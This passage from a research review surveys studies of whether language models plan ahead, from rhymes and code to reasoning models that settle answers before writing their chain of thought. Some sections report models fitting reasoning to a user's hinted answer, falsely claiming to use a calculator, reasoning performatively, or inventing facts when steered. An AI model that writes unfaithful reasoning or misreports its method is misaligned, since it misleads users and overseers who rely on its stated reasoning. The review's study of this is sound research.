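Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of the model, which solved all 11 improvised exercises but only seven of the 13 planned ones. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, though the planned exercises may be harder. In the tetrahedral exercise, the base model had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features restored the correct answer. In the digits exercise, the base model's target was "max", and it never sorted the list. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning helps the model choose the right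 target but does not create the ability to plan.

Two other studies look further ahead in code, but neither tests whether the model uses the information the probes find. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) studied models that repeatedly edit and test real software. Its probes predicted whether the program would pass its tests a given number of steps later. They were scored by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random passing program above a random failing one, so 0.5 means guessing. For one model, the AUC was about 0.8 for the current program and between 0.55 and 0.65 for the program 25 steps later.

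Silva and colleagues describe this as the agent anticipating its future programs. But a typical run had only two edits in 52 steps, and the test result did not change between edits, so the program 25 steps later may often have been the one the agent already had. The probes could also have detected that some tasks were easier than others.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026), a probe used Qwen3 4B's hidden states, before the model wrote anything, to predict whether its program would pass. The probe's AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction from prompt length alone. The difficulty of the task could also explain this result, because a hidden state can carry signs that a problem is hard without representing any part of the solution.

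### Stories and conversation

Prose gives a model more freedom than a grammatical article or a line of code, which makes planning harder to identify. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model would prepare for a word they had chosen. They multiplied the activity of features that promote particular words, such as "night" and "dream", while the models continued 100 openings of simple children's stories. In one story, a girl saw a cat "and started to follow it". With the "night" feature turned up, she saw a cat "in the night". In other stories, "dream" appeared in "recurring dream" or "American dream".

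Larger models more often adapted the words before the target. But even in Qwen3 14B, only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense and prepared for the word. The preparation usually meant completing a familiar phrase. Hanna and Ameisen are not certain, but suggest that the features work by promoting such phrases. The model did not choose the target itself, as with the words injected into Claude's poems.

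*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for planning at the level of plot. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 500 stories each. Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of each event, probes could predict the types of at least the next four events better than guessing from how common each type was.

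For most of that distance, the hidden states offered no clear advantage over the text. Jung and colleagues trained similar predictors on another model's numerical summaries of the story so far, and the probes beat both main text-based predictors only for the next event. A reader who sees an unresolved quarrel can also expect a relationship to change, so predicting later events does not require access to a hidden plan.

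Steering gave mixed results. In OLMo 3.1, an open model, adding a direction for relationship events raised the share of these events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. In Gemma 4, where the probes worked best, steering in either direction reduced the share and often damaged the text. Jung and colleagues applied the steering at every token, so even the OLMo result doesn't show that the model stores an upcoming event at a particular point and acts on it later.

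There is less evidence from conversation. *Latent-IM* (2026) describes a system that uses a speech model's hidden states to manage a dialogue. The researchers found a direction that controls when a reply ends, and varying its strength changed the average length from 71.3 to 10.4 words. The direction could work by making the model more or less likely to stop at each step, without any planned length.

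### Separate mechanisms for separate tasks

Models do not seem to have a single planning mechanism for every kind of text. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little to answering questions. A different head, in layer 39, seemed particularly important for that task. Hanna and Ameisen found a common pattern in which features for a target activate features that prepare for it, but the preparation differs by task. For example, the features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an", while the features for "1" activate features that promote "is".

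Hanna and Ameisen propose that models learn to plan piece by piece, starting where planning most reduces their training loss. A model may learn to choose articles in advance but not to prepare a line of verse. Their comparison of base and instruction-tuned models fits this account. The base models were slightly better at choosing "an", a task close to ordinary text. Only the instruction-tuned models learned to choose "is" reliably, perhaps because their further training included more arithmetic. But Hanna and Ameisen did not vary the training data, so they have not shown that it caused the difference.

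Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, also found that the planning horizon depends on the task. They measured how much information a model's hidden states before the output share with its states at later tokens. In a task based on an artificial grammar, the shared information was mostly about the next token, but in a path-finding task it extended further ahead. The measure shows association, not cause, but together with the differences between circuits it suggests that a model's performance on couplets is a poor predictor of how it plans in other tasks.

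## How far ahead can a response be read from the model's internal state?

Except in couplets and grammatical agreement, researchers seldom know which later word to look for, so several studies instead test how much of the coming text a separate tool can predict from the hidden states at one point. A successful prediction does not mean that the model uses the information, as the rhyme probes at the line break showed. But the distance at which predictions fail roughly indicates how far ahead a plan could reach.

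### The next few words

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to read upcoming words from the internal state of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The researchers took the hidden state at "in" from one layer, inserted it into a run on an unrelated prompt, and checked whether that run would produce the same words. The method worked best with a prompt of ten artificial tokens trained for the purpose. With that prompt and states from the middle layers, the second run matched GPT-J's choice of the token after next, such as "York", in more than 48% of cases. A simple table listing the most common successor to each token matched it in 20.1%.

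Some of this information came from the preceding word. The researchers gave the altered run the word "New" before it had to produce "York". The table also had that word, so the comparison is fair, but the result shows only what the hidden state adds to the preceding word. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token of the real text, which favours predictable passages. Accuracy was 26% where GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where that probability was above 90%. Later words are therefore easiest to read inside names and stock phrases.

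In ordinary text, individual words soon become hard to predict from the model's internal state as the distance grows. As a control for their couplet study, Ma and Rui let three open models continue 1,200 passages of ordinary text and trained linear probes to predict tokens at various distances. A prediction counted as correct if the token was among the probe's five best guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better at any layer than guesses based on how common each token was. In the couplets, rhyming words also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break could predict them far more accurately.

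This contrast suggests that the models represent a distant word mainly when something in the text, such as a rhyme scheme, singles it out. The probes could have missed weaker signals, because 1,000 training passages contain few examples of most words. A probe for exact words would also miss a plan for a topic, which a model could carry out with many different words.

### The next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, looked for such plans at the blank line between two paragraphs. They count information as planning if a tool can decode it before the model writes the corresponding text, which is a much looser standard than Hanna and Ameisen's. Their main model was the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, and they used two methods to turn its hidden states at the blank line into a guess at the next paragraph:

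- They inserted the states from every layer into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt, and let the copy continue.
- They trained a linear map from the states to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which a separate model called SONAR then turned into text.

Each guess's score measures its similarity in meaning to the real paragraph, where 1 is a perfect match. The copy scored 0.43 on average and the linear map 0.55, compared with 0.20 for an empty prompt without the inserted states. A model given the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, so the hidden states were about as useful for guessing the paragraph as its first five tokens. A model given everything before the paragraph scored 0.82.

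The guesses captured the subject much better than the details. Another language model judged that 76% of the linear map's paragraphs were at least in a related field, compared with 4% for the empty prompt. Only 3% of the linear map's paragraphs shared details and some supporting facts with the original, compared with 15% for the copy and 79% with the whole preceding text. However, the copy missed the subject altogether more often than the linear map did.

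Even if the next paragraph's subject can be read from the model's internal state, that is weak evidence of a plan. If an answer has been about volcanoes so far, its next paragraph will probably be about volcanoes too, and the model has to keep track of the current subject to write anything sensible. A baseline that uses an empty prompt is too easy to beat because it lacks this clue. A fairer baseline would guess the next paragraph from the previous one.

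Pochinkov and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having Gemma 2 9B write two paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture. They then inserted hidden states from the tokens around the break into a copy of the model. The second topic became readable only at the break. Over 20 pairs of topics, the copy's text had an average similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 for states before the break, 0.48 for states at the break and 0.65 for states after it.

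If the prompt names both topics, the model doesn't need to store the second one in advance, because attention can retrieve it from the prompt at the break. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models look up a rhyme in much the same way. But the method could also miss a topic that the model had already stored, because it shows what a state makes the model write next, and a state from the middle of a sentence will mostly make the model finish that sentence.

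Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to read an outline of the whole response at the line break after the prompt. The recovered outlines matched the real subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even basic details. Since the prompt already gives the subject, these results are little evidence that a model of this size has an outline before it starts. The researchers allow that an outline might exist in a form that a linear map cannot recover.

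### The whole response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue for a much stronger conclusion, that models plan some features of their entire response as soon as they have read the prompt. They tested four instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters, along with their base versions. Each model always chose the most probable token, and the researchers used small neural networks as probes for six attributes of the response. The last column of the table lists other information in the prompt that might explain a successful prediction.

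| Attribute | Task | Score from guessing | Possible clue in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Answer a user's question | No correlation | How broad the question is |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem | No correlation | How hard the problem is |
| Animal | Add one sentence with a new animal to a story | 25% | The setting of the story |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain in a short sentence, then choose | 20% | Which option is right |
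| Whether the answer is correct | Analyse a medical or science question, then choose | 50% | How hard the question is |
| Whether the model judges a claim correctly | Discuss the claim, then agree or express doubt | 50% | How well known the fact is |

All four category probes beat guessing. For the instruction-tuned models, the predicted lengths and step counts also correlated strongly with the real ones. The probes still worked, though less well, on a second set of prompts for the same task. Within each model family, the attributes were easier to read in larger models.

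The models themselves could not report this information. When Dong and colleagues asked them to estimate the length of their answer before giving it, the base models' estimates barely correlated with the real lengths. Most of the instruction-tuned models did only slightly better, and far worse than the probes. What a model says about the text it is going to write is therefore a poor guide to its internal state, as is what it says about a secret number.

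Some of these results cover a shorter span than the phrase "entire response" suggests. In the story task, the models were asked for a single sentence, and the explanation before a multiple-choice answer was also one sentence long. The researchers also added hidden states from partway through responses, cut off several tokens before the revealing word, so their main scores partly depend on what the models represented after they had begun to respond.

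Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal test using only the last token of the prompt. They took 1,000 openings of children's stories and kept the cases where the model chose one of its four most frequent animals. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. Guessing would score about 0.25. Scores were near 0.6 for Qwen3 8B and 32B, and below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models. In at least some models, then, a probe can read the coming animal before the response begins.

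They then tested whether the model uses this information. They paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal, and at every layer replaced the state at the first prompt's last token with the state at the second prompt's last token. This forced the response to start with the same token as the second prompt's response. But in every model, fewer than 10% of responses contained the second prompt's animal, and more than 70% kept the original one. The model could presumably still use the story's opening sentence to choose an animal, since the replacement didn't affect that sentence.

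The wording of the responses also suggests that the model did not plan which animal to mention. One story about polishing a car continued "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", which would suit many other animals. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning is unlikely here because the words before the animal do not prepare for it.

The patching result rules out a plan held only at the last token of the prompt. The models might represent the animal at several positions, so that changing one has little effect, as Maar and colleagues suggested for answers to questions. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge this, and note that the patch worked better in Llama 3 8B than in the other models. Even so, their result shows that Dong and colleagues' probes are weak evidence of planning. When a model always chooses the most probable token, the prompt determines the whole response, so any sufficiently detailed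 record of the prompt contains enough information to predict it. A probe can learn regularities such as "stories set near water lead to frogs" whether or not the model has already chosen a frog.

This objection is weaker for multiple-choice answers, because a model may well have worked out the right option before it starts to explain. Studies of reasoning models test this more directly.

### Planning to a requested length

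A model might plan the length of its response early, since a writer with a word limit has to decide at the start how much to cover. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, developed a training method that rewards a model for hitting a requested word count and teaches it to count the words in its own finished responses. To test whether the method improved planning, they tried to predict a response's final length from the hidden state at its first generated token.

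They used 100 prompts and three versions of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B: the original, one trained only with the length reward, and one trained with the full method. In all three, the final length was almost unreadable in the early layers and became readable at around layer 10 of 28. Predictions were most accurate for the model trained with the full method. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers form a strategy for the response's length before the model writes it.

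But the prompts stated a target length, so the probe could have been reading that number. This could also explain why the predictions improved with training. In a separate test of how closely the models followed length instructions, the average deviation from the target fell from about 31% in the original model to about 11% with the full method. When responses are closer to the requested length, the request predicts their actual length better, even if the model plans no differently. A better test would be whether the probe can predict which responses will run over or fall short.

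Another of their experiments suggests that representing length and controlling it are separate abilities. When they trained models only to count words in finished text, the models' scores for following length instructions hardly changed. Qwen2.5 3B went from 46.0 to 46.8 out of 100, and Llama 3.2 3B went from 40.9 to 40.7. Counting practice did help when it came before training with the length reward, raising scores by an average of 3.9 points over the reward alone.

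### Measuring the horizon without a probe

A flexible probe may learn a pattern of its own that plays no part in the model. The measure of shared information that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used is meant to avoid this. They trained an auxiliary network to compress all the hidden states before the output into one of a limited number of codes, and did the same for the final state at each later token. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together, and calculated the mutual information between them:

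I(A; B) = sum over all pairs (a, b) of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))]

Suppose each code has two equally common values. If the two codes always agree, only two pairs of values occur, each with probability 0.5. Each pair contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = 0.5 bits, so the total is one bit. If the codes are unrelated, every logarithm is zero and so is the total. The compression discards detail, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare values only within an experiment.

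They applied this to small transformers trained from scratch. On the artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value over ten tokens, but on path-finding it did not fade this way. For paths with two nodes between the start and the goal, the states before the output shared more information with the second node than with the first. This would be expected if the model works backwards from the goal, but the second node may just be easier to determine, since it must connect to a goal that never changes.

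The path-finding models also kept information about routes they did not take. Each graph had two correct paths and one wrong path that did not reach the goal. In models trained to predict only the next token, the internal states before the output shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the wrong path when paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were long. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's "rabbit" and "habit" features represented two candidate words, though the model would write only one.

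Training on several future tokens at once made little difference to the horizon, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report no consistent effect. On the grammar, the shared information faded slightly more slowly than with ordinary training. On long paths, it was spread a little more evenly, and accuracy rose from 60% to 85%. On short paths, the ordinary model was slightly more accurate, at 92% compared with 88%. The extra targets seem to help models solve harder planning problems without reliably making them look further ahead.

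These results don't establish how far ahead ordinary prose can be read from a model's internal state, because the grammar and the graphs are both artificial. The grammar is closer to natural language, and its short horizon agrees with Ma and Rui's result for individual words.

### Base models and models trained on human feedback

Assistants differ from base models partly because developers train them on human feedback, rewarding responses that people prefer. In *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), Li, Shi and colleagues asked whether this training makes a model think further ahead. They trained linear probes on the base and feedback-trained versions of Llama 2 7B to predict tokens one to three places beyond the next one. The probes were more accurate for the feedback-trained model when each model wrote its own text.

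Much of this difference probably comes from the text rather than the hidden states. On its own output, the feedback-trained model gave its most probable token an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base model. Such text is easier to predict by any method. When Li and colleagues swapped the texts, the base model's hidden states predicted the feedback-trained model's words better than the feedback-trained model's hidden states predicted the base model's words, so feedback training does not seem to have added information about upcoming words.

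Li and colleagues also studied whole responses. They collected 100 responses to each of 80 prompts from each kind of model, adjusting the randomness of sampling so that both used a similar variety of phrases. For the feedback-trained model, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in an average of 60 of the 100 responses. When the prompt asked how Python differs from JavaScript, nearly all its responses shared several long passages in the same order, with varied wording in between. The base model's responses had no common structure of this kind. Li and colleagues call the shared passages "anchor spans" and regard them as an implicit blueprint for the response.

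If a model's responses wander and then return to the same sentence, the model may have planned that sentence in advance, which would count against the weak improvisation claim. Alternatively, the sentence may be the most probable one at that stage, whichever words came before it, and the model could write it every time without having represented it earlier. The probes in this study reached only a few tokens ahead, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

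In later work, Dong and colleagues found that the animal, the answer and its correctness were readable in base models too, but length and the number of reasoning steps were much easier to read after fine-tuning. They infer that models learn to plan content in pre-training and need further training to plan structure. The comparison is imperfect because the base models needed worked examples in the prompt to give suitable responses. Hanna and Ameisen's tests of Qwen3 also showed no general gain from tuning, which helped with "is" but not with "an". Further training makes responses more uniform, and so easier to predict, but the evidence that it makes models plan further ahead is weak.

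### Plans that form as the text grows

Most of these studies look for a plan at a fixed point, often the end of the prompt. A plan could also take shape during generation, as each new token narrows what can sensibly follow. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that this happens because a model's own text is more familiar to it than text that people write. They express the idea as a version of Bayes' rule:

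probability of a response given the prompt ∝ how well the response accounts for the prompt × how common such responses are in general

A human-written prompt leaves many responses plausible, so the model's general habits strongly influence its plan at first. As the model adds its own words, the context becomes more familiar, fewer continuations remain plausible, and the plan settles. An early plan would therefore be a poor guide to later text, even in a model that can plan well. Li and colleagues' results support the premise that a model's own text narrows the plausible continuations, since their feedback-trained models were far more confident when continuing their own text than when continuing human writing.

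In the first experiment, Yan and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to guess the heights of randomly chosen British adults, one after another. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses, starting from different heights and always choosing the most probable token. At each comma, the researchers fitted a regression that used the hidden state to predict the number eight tokens later, which is the third guess after the comma. The fit was weak early in the sequences but improved until the hidden states accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

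The guesses were supposed to be independent, so a model that followed the instructions would have been no more predictable at the end than at the beginning. The rise in predictability may mean that the models settled into repetitive patterns, as they often do when they always choose the most probable token. A reader could then predict the third number ahead from the text alone. The regressions also had only 69 examples for thousands of dimensions, and Yan and colleagues describe no test on new sequences. The near-perfect fit for Qwen may therefore be partly an artefact.

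In the second experiment, the models had to continue a series of 64 numbers drawn at random around a fixed average. They then started again with only their own 64 numbers as examples. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number was −1.9 on average after the random examples and 9.4 after its own. With a true average of 50, the figures were 43.7 and 49.2. Llama's later numbers moved back towards the true average, which is why the title refers to a false first step. But Llama did slightly worse after its own examples when the true average was 30, and for Qwen the difference between the two kinds of example was never statistically significant. The experiment shows an initial bias that the model later corrects, which need not involve a plan.

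Dong and colleagues found that their probes for the animal and for the correctness of an answer did well at the start of a response, worse in the middle and better again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overall intention, concentrates on local wording, and then returns to the target as it gets close to producing it. This conflicts with a steady rise, but Yan and colleagues fitted a new regression at every position, whereas Dong and colleagues used the same probes throughout. The dip could therefore mean that the model represents the attribute differently in the middle of a response.

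The late rise appears in both studies, and a simple explanation is that a longer text rules out more continuations. Before the first word of a story, the prompt may leave several animals about equally likely, but the words "a chatty" nearly settle the choice. If plans form in this way, two responses to the same prompt can develop different plans because their early words differed by chance. The weak improvisation claim allows this.

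To show that the model's plan becomes more definite, and not just that the text becomes more predictable, researchers would need to measure two more things at each position: how well a reader can predict the target from the text alone, and how often patching in a state from another response changes the target. If a plan were forming, the patch's influence on later words would grow beyond what the visible text could explain.

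## Do reasoning models settle on an answer before they reason?

A language model often answers more accurately if it first writes out its working, which researchers call a chain of thought. Some models write one because the prompt includes an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write one by default because developers trained them with reinforcement learning, largely by rewarding correct final answers.

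A chain of thought can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. If a model represented its answer before writing the first token, and that representation caused the final answer, the model would be planning much further ahead than the end of a line of verse. If the answer also determined the steps leading to it, the written reasoning would justify a decision the model had already made. But a model can also use writing to work out an answer it does not yet have, because later forward passes read each step it writes.

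### Working backward from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear case of a model fitting its reasoning to an answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, in a prompt where the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model cannot compute such a cosine directly. It wrote 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. Using an attribution graph, the researchers traced this step to features for the user's "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5. Suppressing those features moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's number, the model consistently wrote steps that led to the new number.

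The model did not do this when it could calculate the result. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, it worked from the square root of 64 and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. When the user gave it the cosine problem without suggesting an answer, it claimed to use a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

In the cosine case, the model planned backward from a target the user supplied. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an open model that sticks to an early answer without any hint. Superficial features of the task suggest the answer, and the model keeps it even when its reasoning mentions the premise that should overturn it. The paper calls its evidence from the model's internal states preliminary.

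### Choosing whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied the choice reasoning models make between calling an external tool, such as a weather service, and replying without one. They trained linear probes on two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with questions from two test sets, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first reasoning token, the probes predicted the eventual choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both test sets, where 0.5 is guessing. Accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was almost perfect by the end. The probes' predictions before the reasoning matched their predictions at the end in over 80% of cases.

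To test whether this signal affects the choice, the researchers steered the models with the average difference between the early states that led to tool calls and those that did not. They report that this reversed 7% to 79% of choices, depending on the model and the questions. The table gives results at the strongest setting, with each figure based on 100 examples.

| Model | Questions | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
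|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no choices, so the effect is specific to this direction.

When steering changed the model's choice, the model often reasoned in favor of the new one. In one example, the user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models classified such responses. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering induced a tool call from Qwen3-4B, and in 53 of these they judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call.

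These results do not show that the choice was fixed before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues derived their vector from early states, but they added it throughout the reasoning and at the choice. The same steering induced a tool call from Qwen3-4B in 62% of When2Call examples with reasoning on and 29% with it off, so much of the effect may build up while the model reasons. Some When2Call prompts also list no tools, so a probe could partly be detecting whether a call is possible.

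### Yes-or-no answers

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for early answers to four kinds of yes-or-no question in five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models reason when asked to but have no special training for it. The researchers used a probe to read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In separate tests on 50 questions that a model had answered correctly, they replaced its reasoning with three dots or with a slightly altered version that implied the wrong answer. The table shows the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B.

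| Task | Accuracy without → with reasoning | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism | 87% → 88% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Judge social behaviour | 90% → 89% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Judge a claim about sport | 78% → 89% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Check a logical deduction | 65% → 90% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

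The probe predicts the final answer in advance best on tasks where reasoning helps least. A model can probably recognise in a single pass that an iPhone does not belong in the Second World War, so it has an answer before it writes anything. The probe did less well on logical deductions, where reasoning added 24 percentage points to accuracy, and its AUC in the four smaller models was only 0.69 to 0.78.

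Yet wrong reasoning overturned most of the anachronism answers, which had seemed the most settled, at rates from 52% to 78% across the five models. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form such answers early but hold them "defeasibly", meaning that later text can overturn them.

On the sports questions, the probe predicted Gemma 2 9B's final answers well, but over half of those answers changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots. So an answer the probe can read may not be the one the model would give if it had to answer at once. But the dots may have confused the model, since it was still right 78% of the time when a prompt asked for an immediate answer.

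The researchers also steered the models along the direction the probe had found. This reversed answers more often than random vectors of the same size did, especially in the larger models. Some of the models' arguments then included invented facts, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others were correct but did not support the answer. One model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. But they too steered at every generated token, including the answer, so they acknowledge that the vector may simply have pushed the model towards a different last word.

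The answers of GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, were much harder to read in advance than those of the other models, except for anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on all four tasks. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes the answer depend more on the written reasoning. One reasoning model is weak evidence for that, and the steering method may just work badly on it.

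### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared results on MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer by using a probe that combined the hidden states so far, by prompting the model to answer immediately, and by having another language model identify which answer, if any, the visible text had reached.

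On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the text revealed a conclusion. On the hard ones, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates at which the accuracy of the probe and the text reader changed over the reasoning differed by 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS 120B, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227.

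In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to easy questions, the probe's confidence in one answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. Asked in one of these what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. Signs of rethinking, such as backtracking, are not just a habit of style, since they appeared in 2.0% of steps in these confident responses and 4.5% of steps in the others.

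From these results, a model seems to settle on an answer early when it can recall the answer without reasoning. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 support this, since their answers to the same easy questions were harder to read at the start. Holding a recalled answer ready can count as forward planning, much like representing "Austin" early in a sentence about the capital of Texas, but it does not show that the model chose its reasoning steps to reach that answer.

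When a problem does require reasoning, the answer often settles abruptly partway through. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three models after each sentence and forced an answer, excluding problems that a model could solve without reasoning. On maths, logic and science problems, a single sentence usually accounted for most of the rise in confidence. Gemma 4 26B reached that sentence after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. Before that sentence, the models sometimes gave other answers with high confidence and later changed them.

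Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after this point has little influence on the answer. They changed numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition maths problems. Altering 20% of the numbers after the point left 95% of answers unchanged, while altering 20% of those before it left only 61% unchanged. But when they altered the earlier numbers, they also deleted all the later text, so the model had no chance to correct itself. Altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of answers, so the model could still abandon an answer that looked settled.

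### Timing the answer in a short calculation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured this timing without a probe. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct fill in a short template that ended in a verdict, for example on whether the sum of four numbers is even. At each token, they calculated how strongly the model favoured one verdict over the other:

δ = log P(a "yes" verdict | text so far) − log P(a "no" verdict | text so far)

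A δ of 2 means that "yes" gets about 88% of the combined probability of the two verdicts. The answer counts as stable from the first token where δ is at least 2 for an eventual "yes", or at most −2 for an eventual "no", and after which the preference never switches.

In the three versions of the even-or-odd task, the answer became stable on average 17 to 20 tokens before it appeared. In a task that compared two sums, the average was 31 tokens. The answer appeared after about 43 tokens in the standard even-or-odd task and 37 in the comparison task, so it became stable after roughly 26 tokens and 5 tokens respectively. Comparing sums allows a quick guess from the size of the numbers, but whether a sum is even depends on all of them. Eight responses in the comparison task settled on a wrong answer.

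These intervals are short, and were even shorter in a stricter repetition of the experiment. The definition also uses hindsight, since nobody can tell at the time whether the preference will switch again. Steering the model's hidden states moved δ slightly but did not reliably change the verdict.

### Decisions that form during the reasoning

Some decisions can barely be detected before the reasoning starts. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) gave Qwen3-8B transcripts of group conversations and asked whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the choice with an AUC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976. When they fine-tuned the model to decide without reasoning, a probe predicted its choice at the end of the prompt with an AUC of 0.997, so the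 method can detect an early decision when there is one.

The late probe may partly have detected a conclusion the model had just written, so the researchers also altered the reasoning. Cutting it short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so disrupting the format had its own effect. Without any reasoning, the original model chose to speak in almost every case. Keeping the first half of the reasoning brought decisions closer to the original decisions than filler alone did, so the content of the reasoning had a modest influence.

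In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 tasks using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on those tasks. One task, Parity, asks whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The smaller model counted through the sequence in writing. The probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, no better than guessing, after the model had processed the second-to-last digit, and 0.97 after the last. The probe could not predict the answer from the early states, even though the prompt contained all the information needed to work it out.

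Questions about common sense and general knowledge did produce an early signal. Xu and colleagues regard it as a rough impression, because it was right less often than the answers the model gave without reasoning. The signal still helped decide when to skip reasoning. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B could skip it for 16.2% of common-sense questions and no Parity problems, with almost no loss of accuracy across the tasks.

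### A settled answer or an imminent word?

A reasoning model often writes several possible answers in its chain of thought before it settles on one. Just before it writes one of these answers, its hidden state has to contain the information needed to produce it. A probe that finds an answer at that point may therefore be detecting the next word rather than an answer the model has settled on.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used logic puzzles with several candidate answers to distinguish a decodable answer from a decision. They took hidden states from just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. A probe trained to predict the candidate about to appear was right 96.6% of the time. A probe trained to predict the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Llama 3.1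 8B showed the same pattern. In Qwen3.5-4B's conclusions, a probe could not read the final answer sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it there, but could read it 85.7% of the time one token before.

They also replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. These states strongly affect the next name but seem to have little effect on the model's conclusion. The researchers treat this test as exploratory, and it cannot rule out that the model represents its final answer elsewhere.

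The same paper reports a counterexample. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, a probe that combined all the hidden states so far predicted the final answer much better than it predicted the next option the model would mention. Even before the model had referred to any option, the probe beat a simple baseline by 40 percentage points. When the model answered incorrectly, the probe usually predicted that wrong answer rather than the correct one. Han and colleagues cannot say why this pattern is the reverse of their puzzle results, because they changed the model, the task, the positions and the probe all at once. The puzzle results don't refute the early signals that Boppana and colleagues found on similar multiple-choice questions, but they give reason to distrust probes at points where a model is about to name a candidate.

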